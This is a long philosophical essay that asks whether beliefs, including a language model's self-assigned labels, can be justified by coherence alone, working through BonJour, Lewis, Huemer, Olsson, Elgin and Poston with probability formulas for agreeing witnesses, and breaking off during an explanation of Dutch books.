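# Can a learner's beliefs be justified by internal coherence alone?

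## The question and the ideas it needs

Coherentism is the view that beliefs are justified by how they support one another, and that no belief is justified independently of the others. Coherence is how well the beliefs in a set fit together. The main rival to coherentism in epistemology, the study of knowledge and reasons for belief, is foundationalism, which holds that some beliefs have justification that does not come from other beliefs. The debate goes back to Aristotle. It now has a practical side, because engineers train language models on labels that the models themselves assigned.

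Suppose a language model has to mark each of a thousand statements true or false without an answer key. It tries many labellings, scores each by how well the labels fit together, and keeps the one with the highest score. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments close to this. The model is pretrained, which means that its builders have trained it on a very large amount of text until it predicts well what comes next, before any training for a particular task. Given any passage, it returns a probability for each possible continuation, so it can give the probability that the word "true" follows a statement, with or without the other 999 labelled statements included in the passage.

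What would entitle the model, or the people who use it, to believe the labels? No one compared any of them with the facts. Statement 17 got the label "true" because that label fits well with the labels on statements 212 and 640. Statement 212 got its label because it fits well with other labels, quite possibly including the one on 17.

### The regress of reasons

People's reasons follow the same pattern when someone keeps asking for them. James van Cleve, in *Why Coherence Is not Enough*, sets out the difficulty as four propositions. Each is plausible, and together they imply an endless chain of justified beliefs:

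1. Some beliefs are justified.
2. A belief is justified only if some other belief is a reason for it.
3. A belief can justify another only if it is justified itself.
4. If A is a reason that justifies B, then B cannot be, directly or through intermediaries, a reason that justifies A.

The sceptic avoids the endless chain by denying that any belief is justified. The foundationalist denies that every justified belief needs another belief as its reason, and calls the exceptions basic beliefs. The coherentist denies the last proposition, which rules out mutual support. Van Cleve also lists two less popular positions, those of "positists", who let the chain end in posits that have no justification, and infinitists, who accept all four propositions and the endless chain that follows from them.

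Foundationalists disagree about how much justification a basic belief has on its own. In the strong version, it is certain or infallible. In the moderate version, it can be false but has enough justification for knowledge. In the weak version, it has only a little justification, too little for knowledge, and coherence with other such beliefs has to raise it. This small amount of justification is its initial credibility, the support a belief or report has before anyone counts its agreement with others. The philosopher Susan Haack compares justification to a crossword. The clues, which correspond to experience, make some entries mildly plausible, and the way the entries interlock then confirms them or rules them out.

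A weak foundationalist would therefore require each of the thousand labels to have some slight connection to the facts before their coherence could help justify them. A coherentist hopes that coherence can justify them without that connection, and often cites the case of unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story.

### Whole systems first

Coherentists picture beliefs as a web in which each belief is supported by a sizeable part of the rest. Few defend a simple loop, in which B supports C, A supports B, and C supports A. Such a loop gives no reason for any of the three beliefs, and a larger one is no better, since large loops can "support" anything that small ones can.

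Laurence BonJour gave a more radical reply to the regress in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), one of the most developed defences of coherentism. He rejected the assumption that justification passes along a line from belief to belief. In his view, justification belongs primarily to the whole system, and a single belief is justified only as a member of it. Hauptli (2013), in *Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 5*, lays out the steps: the belief can be inferred from other beliefs in the system; the system as a whole is coherent; the system is therefore justified; and the belief is therefore justified as a member of the system.

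This answers the regress as stated, because no belief has to wait for another to be justified first. But it depends entirely on the step from "coherent" to "justified", and it lets a belief be justified too easily, just by belonging to a coherent system. Suppose 999 labels fit together very well and one fits poorly. If membership is enough, the odd one is as justified as the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* draws the natural conclusion that a belief must itself add to the coherence of its system. The system's size also matters. If it includes everything a person believes, confusion about set theory would undermine that person's belief that they are in pain. A handout from a Harvard epistemology course, *Lecture 17* (2025), suggests matching each belief with its own relevant system, which need not include all the person's beliefs.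 That seems right, though it still has to be explained how to draw the boundary of each system.

On BonJour's account, a coherent system of beliefs must be logically consistent. It should also avoid probabilistic conflict, such as believing something while also believing that it is very unlikely. Coherence rises with the number and strength of the inferential connections between beliefs, and falls when the system splits into unconnected pieces or contains anomalies that nothing in it explains.

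Coherence requires much more than consistency. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* gives the example of the beliefs that Joan is sitting, that 2+2=4 and that tomorrow is Wednesday, which are consistent but don't support one another. Coherence doesn't require each belief to follow logically from the others, though. The beliefs that Moe is wincing, that he is squealing, that he is yelling "that hurts" and that he is in pain are very coherent, even though none of them follows logically from the rest.

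There is no agreed measure of coherence between those extremes. One system may have more connections and another fewer anomalies, and BonJour gave no rule for weighing one against the other. Even the consistency requirement is hard to apply. Christopher Cherniak calculated that testing 138 beliefs with a truth table would take more than twenty billion years, even if checking each row took only as long as light takes to cross a proton. Faster methods exist for many cases, but a learner with a thousand beliefs will usually have to use an approximate search.

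A coherence theory of justification is different from a coherence theory of truth, a much bolder view on which a proposition is true just in case it belongs to a suitably coherent set. If that view were correct, the best-fitting labels might be true by definition, and nobody would need to ask what entitles us to believe them. Some British idealists of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries held such a theory, but few philosophers do now. "I am a coffee cup" fits with "I am not a human", "I am in the kitchen cupboard" and "I weigh 7 ounces", but it is false when a person asserts it. BonJour, like most modern coherentists, held that truth depends on how the world is, so he needed an argument that coherent beliefs tend to be true.

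### Isolation and alternative systems

Two old objections suggest that there is no such argument. The isolation objection is that coherence depends only on relations among beliefs, so a system of beliefs could be perfectly coherent and have no contact with the world it describes. *Lecture 17* illustrates this with "Magic Feldman", who has all the beliefs of the basketball player Magic Johnson and all the experiences of the epistemologist Richard Feldman. He might believe that he is dribbling past a defender while he sees a seminar room. If Johnson's beliefs are fully coherent, then so are Magic Feldman's, and a pure coherentist has to count them all as justified.

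According to the alternative systems objection, any coherent system has incompatible rivals that are just as coherent. The traditional example is a consistent fairy tale. In the labelling case, one labelling might mark the true statements as true, and another might mark the statements that most people believe as true. Both could be quite coherent, but they would differ on every popular misconception in the list.

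Coherentists usually answer by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience. BonJour gave this role to "cognitively spontaneous" beliefs, which arise without inference, as when someone glances at a table and finds themselves believing there is a cup on it. He added an Observation Requirement, under which a system of justified beliefs about the world must include the belief that a reasonable variety of its spontaneous beliefs are likely to be true.

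Whether coherence alone still justifies beliefs depends on where the special beliefs get their credibility. If they have some of their own, the view is a form of weak foundationalism, which is how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says such theories are often classified. If they get it only from the rest of the system, as BonJour intended, the objections still apply, because Magic Feldman can also believe that his basketball beliefs arose spontaneously and that beliefs of this kind are usually true.

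BonJour replied that a system must actually be believed and used, and that an arbitrary one would soon lose its coherence because the spontaneous beliefs it predicted would not occur. But to know which spontaneous beliefs do occur, a person needs an awareness of their own mind that does not itself rest on coherence. BonJour conceded this in *Haack on Justification and Experience* (1997), writing that a coherentist can build in a "semblance of empirical input" but cannot guarantee real input. Partly under Haack's influence, he gave up thoroughgoing coherentism, though he still expected the correct theory to have a large coherentist component. Haack had argued in *Coherentism Discomposed* (1992) that the Observation Requirement is ambiguous, and that the reading a coherentist can accept does not guarantee empirical input.

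Catherine Elgin, a more recent defender of a broadly coherentist view, proposes that perception deserves special weight because people who accept what they perceive end up with belief systems that stay coherent as new perceptions arrive. Van Cleve replies that a single-minded fantasist could achieve the same stability by accepting each new fantasy. Another option is to count experiences as part of the system, along with beliefs. This handles the case of Magic Feldman, whose experiences clash with his beliefs, but it means that coherence among his beliefs alone no longer determines whether they are justified.

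### What "justified" can mean

Coherentists usually answer the alternative systems objection by saying that someone with a radically different but equally coherent set of beliefs is justified in holding hers, just as I am justified in holding mine. Some philosophers find this obviously right, and others think it concedes the objection. Much of that disagreement comes from using "justified" in different senses.

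Calling a belief justified may mean that it is likely to be true. Alston (1985), in *Concepts of Epistemic Justification*, comes close to this when he asks whether a person's grounds are "sufficiently indicative" of the truth of what they believe. Hauptli (2013), in *Lectures on Bonjour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 8*, reports that BonJour likewise wanted a theory of justification to come with an argument that people who follow its standards are likely to arrive at truth. In this sense of "justified", the stock reply fails, because when two people contradict each other, their beliefs cannot both be likely to be true.

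"Justified" may also mean that a belief meets the learner's own standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) discusses Ali, who believes that he is Superman, that Superman can fly, and that he himself cannot. An observer can see that these beliefs conflict without knowing anything else about Ali. If Ali instead came to believe that he could fly, the conflict would vanish, but the new belief would have no better support than the old ones gave it. Alston describes a related case of a person raised in an isolated community who accepts its traditions and has never met a reason to doubt them. Nobody could blame this person, though the traditions may be very poor evidence. A believer can be blameless or free of internal conflict, which are not quite the same, and still be wrong about nearly everything.

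In another sense, a belief is justified if its holder can defend it to someone who starts from different assumptions. Leite (2004), in *On Justifying and Being Justified*, argues that being justified is ordinarily a matter of being able to defend the belief adequately when asked. Alston disagrees, holding that someone who sees milk on the table is justified in believing it is there without having shown this to anybody. Alvin Goldman, who traces justification to the processes that produce a belief, also leaves open whether the believer can state a justification. Defending a belief to a critic who shares few of one's premises is harder than what Leite requires. McPherson, in *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism*, mentions the view that G. E. Moore's argument from the existence of his own hands to the existence of an external world may help to justify belief in that world and still be useless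 against a sceptic.

The thousand labels can pass any one of these tests and fail another. They might be 95 percent correct even though nobody can show it, or they might be exactly the labels that are most probable under the model and still be wrong half the time. The obvious way to persuade a doubter is an external check, meaning information about whether a belief is true that does not come from the source or learner being assessed. For example, someone could look up fifty of the statements in a reference work that the doubter trusts.

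### A learner as prior, rule and data

Probability theory gives a way to say how much such a check is worth. It describes a learner by three things: a prior, which is the set of probabilities it assigns before it takes in the data in question; the data; and a rule for moving from one set of probabilities to the next. The standard rule is that after learning E, and nothing more, the learner's new probability for a hypothesis H is its old probability for H given E. Bayes' theorem shows how to calculate it:

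P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(E | H) is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true. Let H be that each label has a 90 percent chance of being right, and let the only alternative be that each has a 50 percent chance. Suppose a learner starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of 0.5, then checks three statements at random and finds all three labels correct. The probability of that result is 0.9³ = 0.729 if H is true and 0.5³ = 0.125 if it is not, so P(E) is 0.5 × 0.729 + 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.427. The new probability of H is 0.3645 / 0.427, or about 0.85. A learner who had started with a probability of 0.01 for H would have reached only about 0.06 from the same three checks. There is a long-standing dispute over which starting probability is right, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* lists as "the problem of the priors".

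Both learners' degrees of belief conform to the axioms of probability, a property Bayesians call probabilistic coherence. This differs from the mutual support BonJour had in mind, and a learner can be probabilistically coherent while believing very odd things.

Instead of the three checks, the data could be that the labels fit together unusually well. Coin tosses would hardly ever produce such a fit, so it is strong evidence against coin tossing. But if good fit is equally probable whether the labels follow the truth or popular opinion, the two values of P(E | H) are equal and the fit doesn't change the odds between those hypotheses. How much good fit should change a learner's beliefs therefore depends on probabilities it had before it looked at the labels. A pretrained model got its probabilities from text written by people, many of whom could observe what they were describing, so the model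 may have had some information about the world before the labelling began.

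## Can agreement create credibility that no source has alone?

Philosophers have mostly used examples about witnesses to study whether coherence needs some information to start from. C. I. Lewis, whose 1946 book *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* began the modern debate, imagined several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same detailed story. He concluded that their agreement can make the story very probable, even if each report alone is weak evidence and the story was improbable to begin with. Witnesses who were not telling the truth could have told any of a huge number of other stories, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence for them to agree.

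He wanted to apply the argument to memory. In his view, what people seem to remember is slightly credible just because they seem to remember it, and the fit among their memories makes it more credible. Roche, in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, quotes him as holding that without that slight credibility, "no extent of congruity" among memories would make any of them credible.

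BonJour replied, in the 1985 book that defended coherentism, that Lewis's own example proves the opposite. As long as the witnesses are independent, enough agreement will leave truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if all of them are habitual liars. If that is right, beliefs with no individual credibility could justify one another, and coherentists don't need to assume initial credibility. BonJour later gave up coherentism, but other philosophers kept working on the argument, and probability theory can settle much of it.

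### What two witnesses are worth

George Boole gave a formula for agreeing witnesses in 1857. Suppose that two people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and that one is right with probability p and the other with probability q. They agree if both are right, which has probability pq, or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). So the probability that they are right, given that they agree, is

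pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

If two sources are each right 60 percent of the time, the probability that they are right when they agree is 0.36 / 0.52, or 0.69. If each is right half the time, it is 0.5. If each is right only 10 percent of the time, it is about 0.01, so their both saying yes is good evidence that the answer is no. Van Cleve points out that Boole's formula seems to vindicate Lewis, whom he reads as requiring that each report be more probable than not.

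Most questions have more than two possible answers, though, and in 1997 Michael Huemer published a formula that allows for this. Let there be n possible answers, all equally likely beforehand, and let each witness be right with probability p. A mistaken witness is equally likely to give any of the n − 1 wrong answers, so each particular wrong answer has probability (1 − p)/(n − 1). Both witnesses are right with probability p². They both give the same wrong answer with probability (n − 1) × [(1 − p)/(n − 1)]², which simplifies to (1 − p)²/(n − 1). Dividing the first by the sum of the two, and clearing the fraction, gives the probability that the agreed answer is right:

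(n − 1)p² / ((n − 1)p² + (1 − p)²)

With n = 2, this is Boole's formula for two equally good witnesses. The table shows its values in some other cases. In this model, the probability that an answer is correct after one witness has given it is p.

| Possible answers | Before any report | After one report | After two that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
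| 100 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

(Van Cleve's chapter prints 0.86 where the table has 0.95. The formula gives 0.95; 0.86 would be right for three agreeing witnesses and ten answers.)

BonJour was right that agreement among witnesses can make a story probable even when each witness is far more likely to lie than to tell the truth. If each witness is right one time in ten about a question with a hundred possible answers, an answer has a probability of 0.55 when two of them agree on it and 0.93 when three do. But each report is already evidence by itself, since it raises the probability of an answer from 0.01 to 0.10. Agreement has no effect when a single report leaves the probability unchanged, as when there are ten possible answers and each witness's chance of being right, p, is 0.10. This holds for any number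 of answers n, because the formula gives 1/n whenever p = 1/n.

Much of the dispute therefore depends on what "credibility" means. It can mean that a report makes a claim more probable than not, or only that the report makes the claim more probable than it was before. *Why Bayesian Coherentism Isn't Coherentism* draws a similar distinction between a proposition's probability and its force as evidence. Roche argues that BonJour meant "more probable than not", in which case BonJour and Lewis could both be right if Lewis required only that reports raise probabilities. Whether agreement can create credibility depends on the change from the starting probability, because a witness whose report raises the probability of a suspect's guilt from 1 percent to 10 percent has supplied information, however often that witness lies.

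The formula also assumes that mistaken witnesses scatter evenly over the wrong answers. An example in Elgin's *Non-Foundationalist Epistemology* (2005) shows why this matters. Someone has stolen a Latin book from a school locker, and the three witnesses are all unreliable. Anne misses her surroundings because she is doing proofs in her head, Ben forgets his glasses, and Chauncy lies. They are not on speaking terms, yet all three say that the thief had spiked green hair. Anne and Ben tend to fill gaps with plausible guesses, so if the witnesses had described a typical thief, a shared stereotype might have explained the match. But nobody's stereotype of a textbook thief has green hair, so the best explanation is that they saw him.

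Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, one of whom has a police record. Witnesses name the culprit 30 percent of the time, and if the suspect with the record is innocent, half of their wrong answers name him. A witness therefore names him with probability 0.30 if he is guilty and 0.35 if he is innocent. Two independent accusations then *lower* the probability of his guilt from 0.10 to about 0.08. The witnesses haven't colluded, but they share a prejudice, much as a thousand labels might reflect the same popular misconception.

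### When each report is worthless

The result for p = 1/n is a case of a more general theorem, which Huemer proved for two witnesses in 1997 and Erik Olsson later generalised. Let W₁ be the fact that the first witness asserts A, and W₂ the fact that the second does. The theorem has two assumptions:

- Neither report alone changes the probability of A: P(A | W₁) = P(A) and P(A | W₂) = P(A).
- The reports are independent given the truth about A: once it is settled whether A is true, learning what one witness said doesn't change the probability of what the other says.

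By Bayes' theorem, P(A | W₁) = P(W₁ | A) × P(A) / P(W₁). If P(A | W₁) = P(A), then P(W₁ | A) must equal P(W₁). But P(W₁) is a weighted average of P(W₁ | A) and P(W₁ | not-A), and if one of two numbers equals their average, so does the other. The first witness is therefore just as likely to assert A when it is false as when it is true. Call this probability k, and the corresponding probability for the second witness m. By independence, the two reports together have probability km whether A is true or false. The agreement therefore has no effect on the probability of A, since P(A | W₁, W₂) = km × P(A) / km = P(A).

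The same steps work for any number of witnesses. In one of Roche's examples, twenty witnesses independently say that Smith, one of ten suspects, did it. If no witness has any individual credibility, the probability that Smith did it stays at 0.1.

If twenty witnesses, each as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller, all name Smith, their agreement is strong evidence, because twenty liars would hardly all pick the same person. Olsson and Tomoji Shogenji answered that each such witness's word is already evidence on its own. If a witness always tells the truth or always lies, with equal chances, a single accusation raises the probability that Smith is guilty from 0.1 to 0.5. An accusation is no evidence only if the witness is nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller. Three witnesses of that kind are all truthful with probability 0.001. They are all lying with probability 0.729, and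 three liars name the same innocent person with probability 1/81, so they all lie and agree with probability 0.009. If all three accuse Smith, the odds of guilt are therefore 1 to 9, the same as before anyone spoke.

A defender of BonJour could object that this leaves out the most important effect of agreement, which is to give the listener evidence about whether the witnesses are reliable. Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, sets out a model of Olsson's that includes this effect. Two witnesses say that Forbes committed a crime. Either both stood close by and are perfectly reliable, or both were far away and guessed, each naming Forbes with a probability equal to his prior probability of guilt. Suppose that this prior and the probability that the witnesses are reliable are both 0.1. One accusation raises the probability that Forbes is guilty to 0.19 but leaves the probability that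 the witness is reliable at 0.1. Two accusations raise the probability of guilt to 0.57 and the probability that the witnesses are reliable to 0.53.

So agreement can reveal something that no single report reveals, but only because the listener gave the witnesses some chance of being reliable at the start. That chance already gives each accusation some weight. If the listener is certain that the witnesses are guessing, neither one accusation nor two will change the probability of guilt. Olsson proved that in this model agreement raises that probability only if a single accusation does too.

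### Dropping independence

Huemer originally took his theorem to refute coherentism. He began to change his mind in *Weak Bayesian Coherentism* (2007) and withdrew the claim in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (2011). Huemer argues that the independence assumption is there to exclude witnesses who copy each other, and that a weaker assumption is enough for that. A coherentist needs to assume only that, once the first witness has asserted A, the second is more likely to assert it if A is true than if A is false.

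Suppose that a claim A has a prior probability of 0.5 and that there are two witnesses. If A is true, both assert it with probability 0.4, neither does with probability 0.4, and each asserts it alone with probability 0.1. If A is false, the probabilities are 0.1 for both, 0.1 for neither, and 0.4 for each alone. Each witness asserts A half the time whether or not it is true, so one witness's report leaves the probability of A at 0.5. But if both assert A, its probability rises to 0.8.

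This does refute the claim that worthless reports can never add up to evidence, because the information can be in the relation between the reports. Cryptographers rely on the same fact when they split a message into two parts, each of which looks random and reveals nothing without the other. But somebody had to know the message to split it. Likewise, something must have linked these two witnesses to the truth about A, since their reports tend to match when A is true and differ when it is false.

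In the example, the probability of A also rises to 0.8 if *neither* witness asserts it, which is absurd. Huemer shows that this problem doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If the first witness's report doesn't change the probability of A by itself, but raises it when the second witness agrees, it must lower it when the second doesn't. And if the second witness's not asserting A is also neutral by itself, it must raise the probability of A when the first doesn't assert A either. Any coherentist who keeps the original definition of a worthless report therefore has to count the fact that neither witness asserts A as evidence for A.

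Huemer therefore redefines what it is for a report to have no credibility alone. On the new definition, the probability of A stays the same if one witness asserts it *and the other does not*. The following distribution satisfies this, again with a prior of 0.5:

| Who asserts A | Probability if A is true | Probability if A is false | Resulting probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.80 |
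| Only the first | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Only the second | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.29 |

If both witnesses assert A, its probability rises to 0.8. If only one does, it stays at 0.5, and if neither does, it now falls, as it should. But a listener who has heard the first witness assert A and doesn't yet know what the second will say should already assign A a probability of 0.67, because the first witness asserts A with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false.

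This happens with any choice of numbers. The probability of A after one report is an average of its probability if the other witness agrees, which is higher than the prior, and its probability if the other doesn't, which equals the prior. The average has to be higher than the prior. So on Huemer's new definition, every report that "has no credibility alone" has some credibility in the old sense.

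A coherentist could reply that the 0.67 depends on agreement still to come. The first report counts only because there is a 56 percent chance that the second witness will confirm it, and if that confirmation fails, the gain disappears. This differs from Lewis's picture, in which a report has some weight of its own. I don't think it rescues the idea that coherence alone justifies, because the listener still has to assume that the witnesses are four times as likely to agree on A when it is true as when it is false. Huemer made nearly this point in his 2006 review of Olsson's *Against Coherence*, where he found it no clearer how a coherentist could justify the weaker assumption than how one could justify independence together with individual credibility. In 2011 he concluded only that probability theory alone doesn't refute coherentism, though he still found it implausible.

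### More coherent, less probable

Even if coherentists accept some initial credibility, no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets of reports is more likely to be true, other things being equal. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved this in 2003, as did Olsson in 2005. Both theorems assume that the reports are individually credible and independent given the facts, and that coherence depends only on the probabilities of the reported claims and their logical combinations, not on who reported them. The theorems cover every measure of that sort, so they don't depend on which of the rival measures is best.

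Bovens and Hartmann compare sets of three claims, keeping fixed both the reliability of the witnesses and the prior probability that all three claims are true. For example, in each of two sets, all three claims are true with probability 0.1. In the first set, exactly two claims are false otherwise. In the second, exactly one is false with probability 0.15 and all three are false with probability 0.75. If witnesses are a tenth as likely to report a claim when it is false as when it is true, the probability that the whole set is true, given the reports, is 0.92 for the first set and 0.86 for the second. If they are half as likely, the probabilities are 0.31 and 0.37, so the second set is now more likely to be true. Whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, that set is therefore less likely to be true at some level of reliability. A measure can't avoid this problem by ranking the sets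 as equally coherent, because on Bovens and Hartmann's definition they would then have to be equally probable.

Olsson uses two witnesses who make the same claim. He holds fixed the initial probability that they are reliable, but lets the prior probability of the claim vary. For example, in each of two investigations, both witnesses accuse the same man. His prior probability of guilt is 0.1 in one and 0.5 in the other. Each witness is independently either perfectly reliable or guessing. If there is a 50 percent chance that a witness is reliable, the accusations raise the probability of guilt to 0.93 and 0.90 respectively. If the chance is only 2 percent, they raise it to 0.14 and 0.52. So if a measure gives the two cases different degrees of coherence, the more coherent case will have the lower probability of guilt at one of these levels of reliability. Olsson's proof extends this result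 to every measure whose value for agreeing witnesses depends on the prior probability of their claim.

Huemer rejects several of the assumptions. If one witness tells an unlikely story five times, the contents are the same as if five witnesses had told it once each, but only the five witnesses' reports are impressively coherent. So coherence can't depend on content alone. He also argues that "other things being equal" should include each individual claim's prior probability. This condition fails in both examples above. If the three claims in each set are alike, each has a prior of 0.4 in the first set and 0.2 in the second, and the accused man's guilt has priors of 0.1 and 0.5.

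Holding that fixed seems reasonable, but with two claims, fixing the probability of each and the probability that both are true fixes all the other probabilities too, so no difference in coherence is left to test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that adding more such conditions could make coherence lead to truth by definition. It also reports a less drastic response based on Staffan Angere's computer simulations, in which the more coherent set was usually the more probable one under nearly all the established measures of coherence. The theorems rule out a guarantee that the more coherent set is more probable, but coherence could still be a useful rule of thumb. These theorems matter less than the one about worthless reports to whether coherence can justify beliefs from nothing, because they assume the reports have some credibility from the start.

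### Two defences of BonJour

Roche accepts the mathematics but denies that it counts against coherentism. BonJour's character Norman is reliably clairvoyant but has no idea that he is. When clairvoyance leads Norman to believe that the President is in New York, his belief makes it more probable that the President is there, so it is individually credible in the theorems' sense. But he has no reason for his belief, and a coherentist will say that it isn't justified at all. Coherentists can therefore admit that beliefs are individually credible while denying that any belief has justification independent of other beliefs.

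I think Roche is right that a statistical link to the facts is different from a justification. His argument saves coherentism as a theory of what justification consists in, but it doesn't show that coherence can do without the link, and in fact it requires one. Roche suggests that a fair test of coherentism would assume ignorance about whether the believer's ways of forming beliefs are reliable, which he represents by making reliable and unreliable processes equally likely. But in the Smith example, with ten suspects, a witness who is equally likely to be a truth-teller or a liar raises the probability that the named suspect is guilty from 0.1 to 0.5. Olsson had already objected that such "ignorance" automatically gives each report some credibility. An equal chance of reliability is therefore a generous assumption about how beliefs are connected to the world.

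Poston's defence starts from a true story. He noticed a strange shadow in his young son's room at night and dismissed it. A day later the boy, who was about two, said something like "snake". A few days after that, his six-year-old daughter, who often pretended to see animals, said the same. None of these events had moved him on its own, but together they made him search the room, where he found a snake. On Poston's account, he learned from the coherence of the reports that each had been relevant all along. Under the theorem, agreement has no force if the reports are individually irrelevant, but a person doesn't have to be moved by the individual reports first.

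To fit this into probability theory, Poston treats the initial dismissal as an assumption with probability 1, like the assumption that a coin from one's pocket is fair. Any sensible person would stop assuming the coin is fair after 723 heads in 1,000 tosses, but the standard rule for learning from evidence doesn't allow this, because it never lowers a probability of 1. Poston therefore adopts Christopher Meacham's rule, which lets a person start again from their underlying standards of evidence.

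This describes well how people change their minds, but the standards have the same role here that initial credibility had for Lewis. A run of heads counts against the coin being fair because a biased coin would produce such runs, and that was already true at the first toss. Three mentions of a snake are alarming because snakes sometimes cause people to mention snakes. Poston offers another model that keeps the standard rule by adding a separate statement, C, that the evidence is coherent. A lone report together with not-C leaves the probability of the hypothesis at 0.5, while two reports together with C raise it to about 0.98. But this model has the same consequence as Huemer's redefinition. In Poston's table of probabilities, one report without any information about C already raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.66 or 0.90, depending on the report.

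*Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence* (Poston, 2021) uses ECHO, a model by the philosopher Paul Thagard, instead of probability. ECHO divides statements into accepted and rejected so as to satisfy as many constraints as possible. For example, a hypothesis and the evidence it explains should be accepted together, but contradictory hypotheses should not. With one witness, "truthful" and "misleading" explain the report equally well, and each scores 2. With two agreeing witnesses who have had no observed contact, the best division accepts that both are truthful and independent, and it scores 12.

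The credibility that seems to come from nothing here depends on the evidence that nobody saw the witnesses in contact. Without it, nothing would separate this result from the division on which both witnesses are misleading and have colluded, which scores 11. The example also omits the hypothesis that both drew on the same stereotype, which would explain the match without any contact. The tie in the single-witness case is less neutral than it looks, too. With ten suspects, being undecided between "truthful" and "misleading" would mean giving the accused man an even chance of being guilty, a large increase from one in ten. Poston accepts elsewhere that coherence can't raise a belief's probability unless the data have some initial probability (quoted in Syndicate's *Reason and Explanation*, a discussion of his 2014 book). He supplies that initial probability by holding that merely believing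 something gives it some merit.

### Courtrooms and novels

All these calculations take the witnesses' reports as given, and Van Cleve argues that this hides another kind of initial credibility. A juror who has reason to think that the trial is happening in a dream or a novel should not be swayed by how well the testimony fits together, because the juror has to know that the reports really occurred. Likewise, for apparent memories to support one another, the person must know that they have them. Van Cleve thinks that this knowledge can't come from coherence and needs more than a slight presumption in its favor, so he prefers moderate foundationalism to weak foundationalism. The one alternative he finds plausible is that an apparent memory makes its content credible just by occurring, whether or not the person knows that it occurred. A pure coherentist can't accept that either, because it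 puts part of the justification outside the person's beliefs.

Elgin replies in *Weaving the Web of Belief* that people can be wrong even about how things seem to them. Someone on a station platform thinks they hear a distant train whistle. Nobody else reacts, no train comes, and they remember that they are prone to wishful thinking, so they conclude that they only imagined hearing it. A belief about one's own experience can therefore start with little credibility, and coherence can overturn it. The example works well against anyone who thinks such beliefs are certain. It works less well against van Cleve, because the person relies on other experiences, of motionless passengers and an empty track, to correct this one. Those experiences must have some credibility at the start, though how much remains open.

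Coherent novels are a harder test for Elgin's view. *Middlemarch* is much more coherent than the testimony about the green-haired thief, but nobody should believe it for that reason. Roche, in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, quotes Lewis as saying that a novel's coherence can never have "the slightest weight" in favour of taking it as fact. Elgin agrees about novels and adds a condition to coherentism, which is that coherence justifies an account only when the best explanation of the coherence is that the account is at least roughly true. The best explanation of *Middlemarch*'s coherence is George Eliot's skill.

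The condition gives the right answer, and the witness formulas show why. A novelist can make twenty characters agree as easily about something false as about something true, so their agreement is equally probable either way. But a reader can't learn this from the novel's sentences. They have to know how novels are written, just as the theft's investigators had to know that Anne, Ben and Chauncy don't talk to each other. Elgin would say that this knowledge belongs to a larger coherent system, but then someone has to judge whether truth best explains that system's coherence too.

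Elgin answers that not every sentence is a candidate for acceptance. She starts from "deliverances", which are representations that present themselves to a person as true, such as perceptions and beliefs. These have a slight "initial tenability", which they can easily lose. The sentences of a novel have none for a reader who knows that it is fiction. Elgin says that her view could count as a coherence theory or as a very weak foundationalism, and that the label doesn't matter. Van Cleve calls the view broadly coherentist, but he denies that it differs from foundationalism just because initial tenability can be lost, or increased by coherence. He cites Roderick Firth, who suggested that a minimal foundationalist could say the same of basic beliefs. Because Elgin relies on initial tenability, she sides with Lewis rather than BonJour on whether agreement can create credibility that no source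 has alone.

Her best argument for the power of coherence is her reply to van Cleve's example of a single-minded fantasist, who doesn't know that his story is fiction. She argues that a deluded system of beliefs is very difficult to keep coherent. A patient who believes he is Napoleon in exile can take the nurses for courtiers and his critics for traitors. But he also has to believe that everyone around him is speaking French, that the electric lights are candles and that the cars outside are carriages, and he can't explain the lifts, telephones and televisions. His beliefs will therefore be much less coherent than most people's. That is probably true of actual patients, but only because they keep making observations that they didn't choose and can't stop. If the same man were shut in a dark, silent room, his beliefs could become more coherent without becoming any more accurate.

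## Probabilistic coherence and the priors it permits

The calculations about witnesses assumed that the listener's degrees of belief obeyed the axioms of probability, and that the listener started with probabilities for the suspect's guilt and the witnesses' reliability. There are good arguments for obeying the axioms, but they allow almost any starting probabilities.

A credence, or degree of belief, is a number that measures how confident someone is in a statement. Credences are probabilistically coherent if they satisfy three axioms. No credence is below 0. Any statement that has to be true, such as "A or not-A", has a credence of 1. And if two statements can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of the credences in each. So a person's credences in A and in not-A must add up to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it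 won't is incoherent.

### A certain loss

Suppose this person will pay $0.60 for a bet that returns $1 if it rains, and $0.60 for a bet that returns $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells them both bets for $1.20. Exactly one of the bets will pay, so the person gets $1 back and loses $0.20 whether or not it rains. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. If the credences were 0.4 and 0.4, the bookmaker would buy the bets instead, paying $0.80 for a certain $1. If the credences add up to 1, the two bets together cost exactly $1, so the bookmaker can't guarantee a profit by selling both or buying both.

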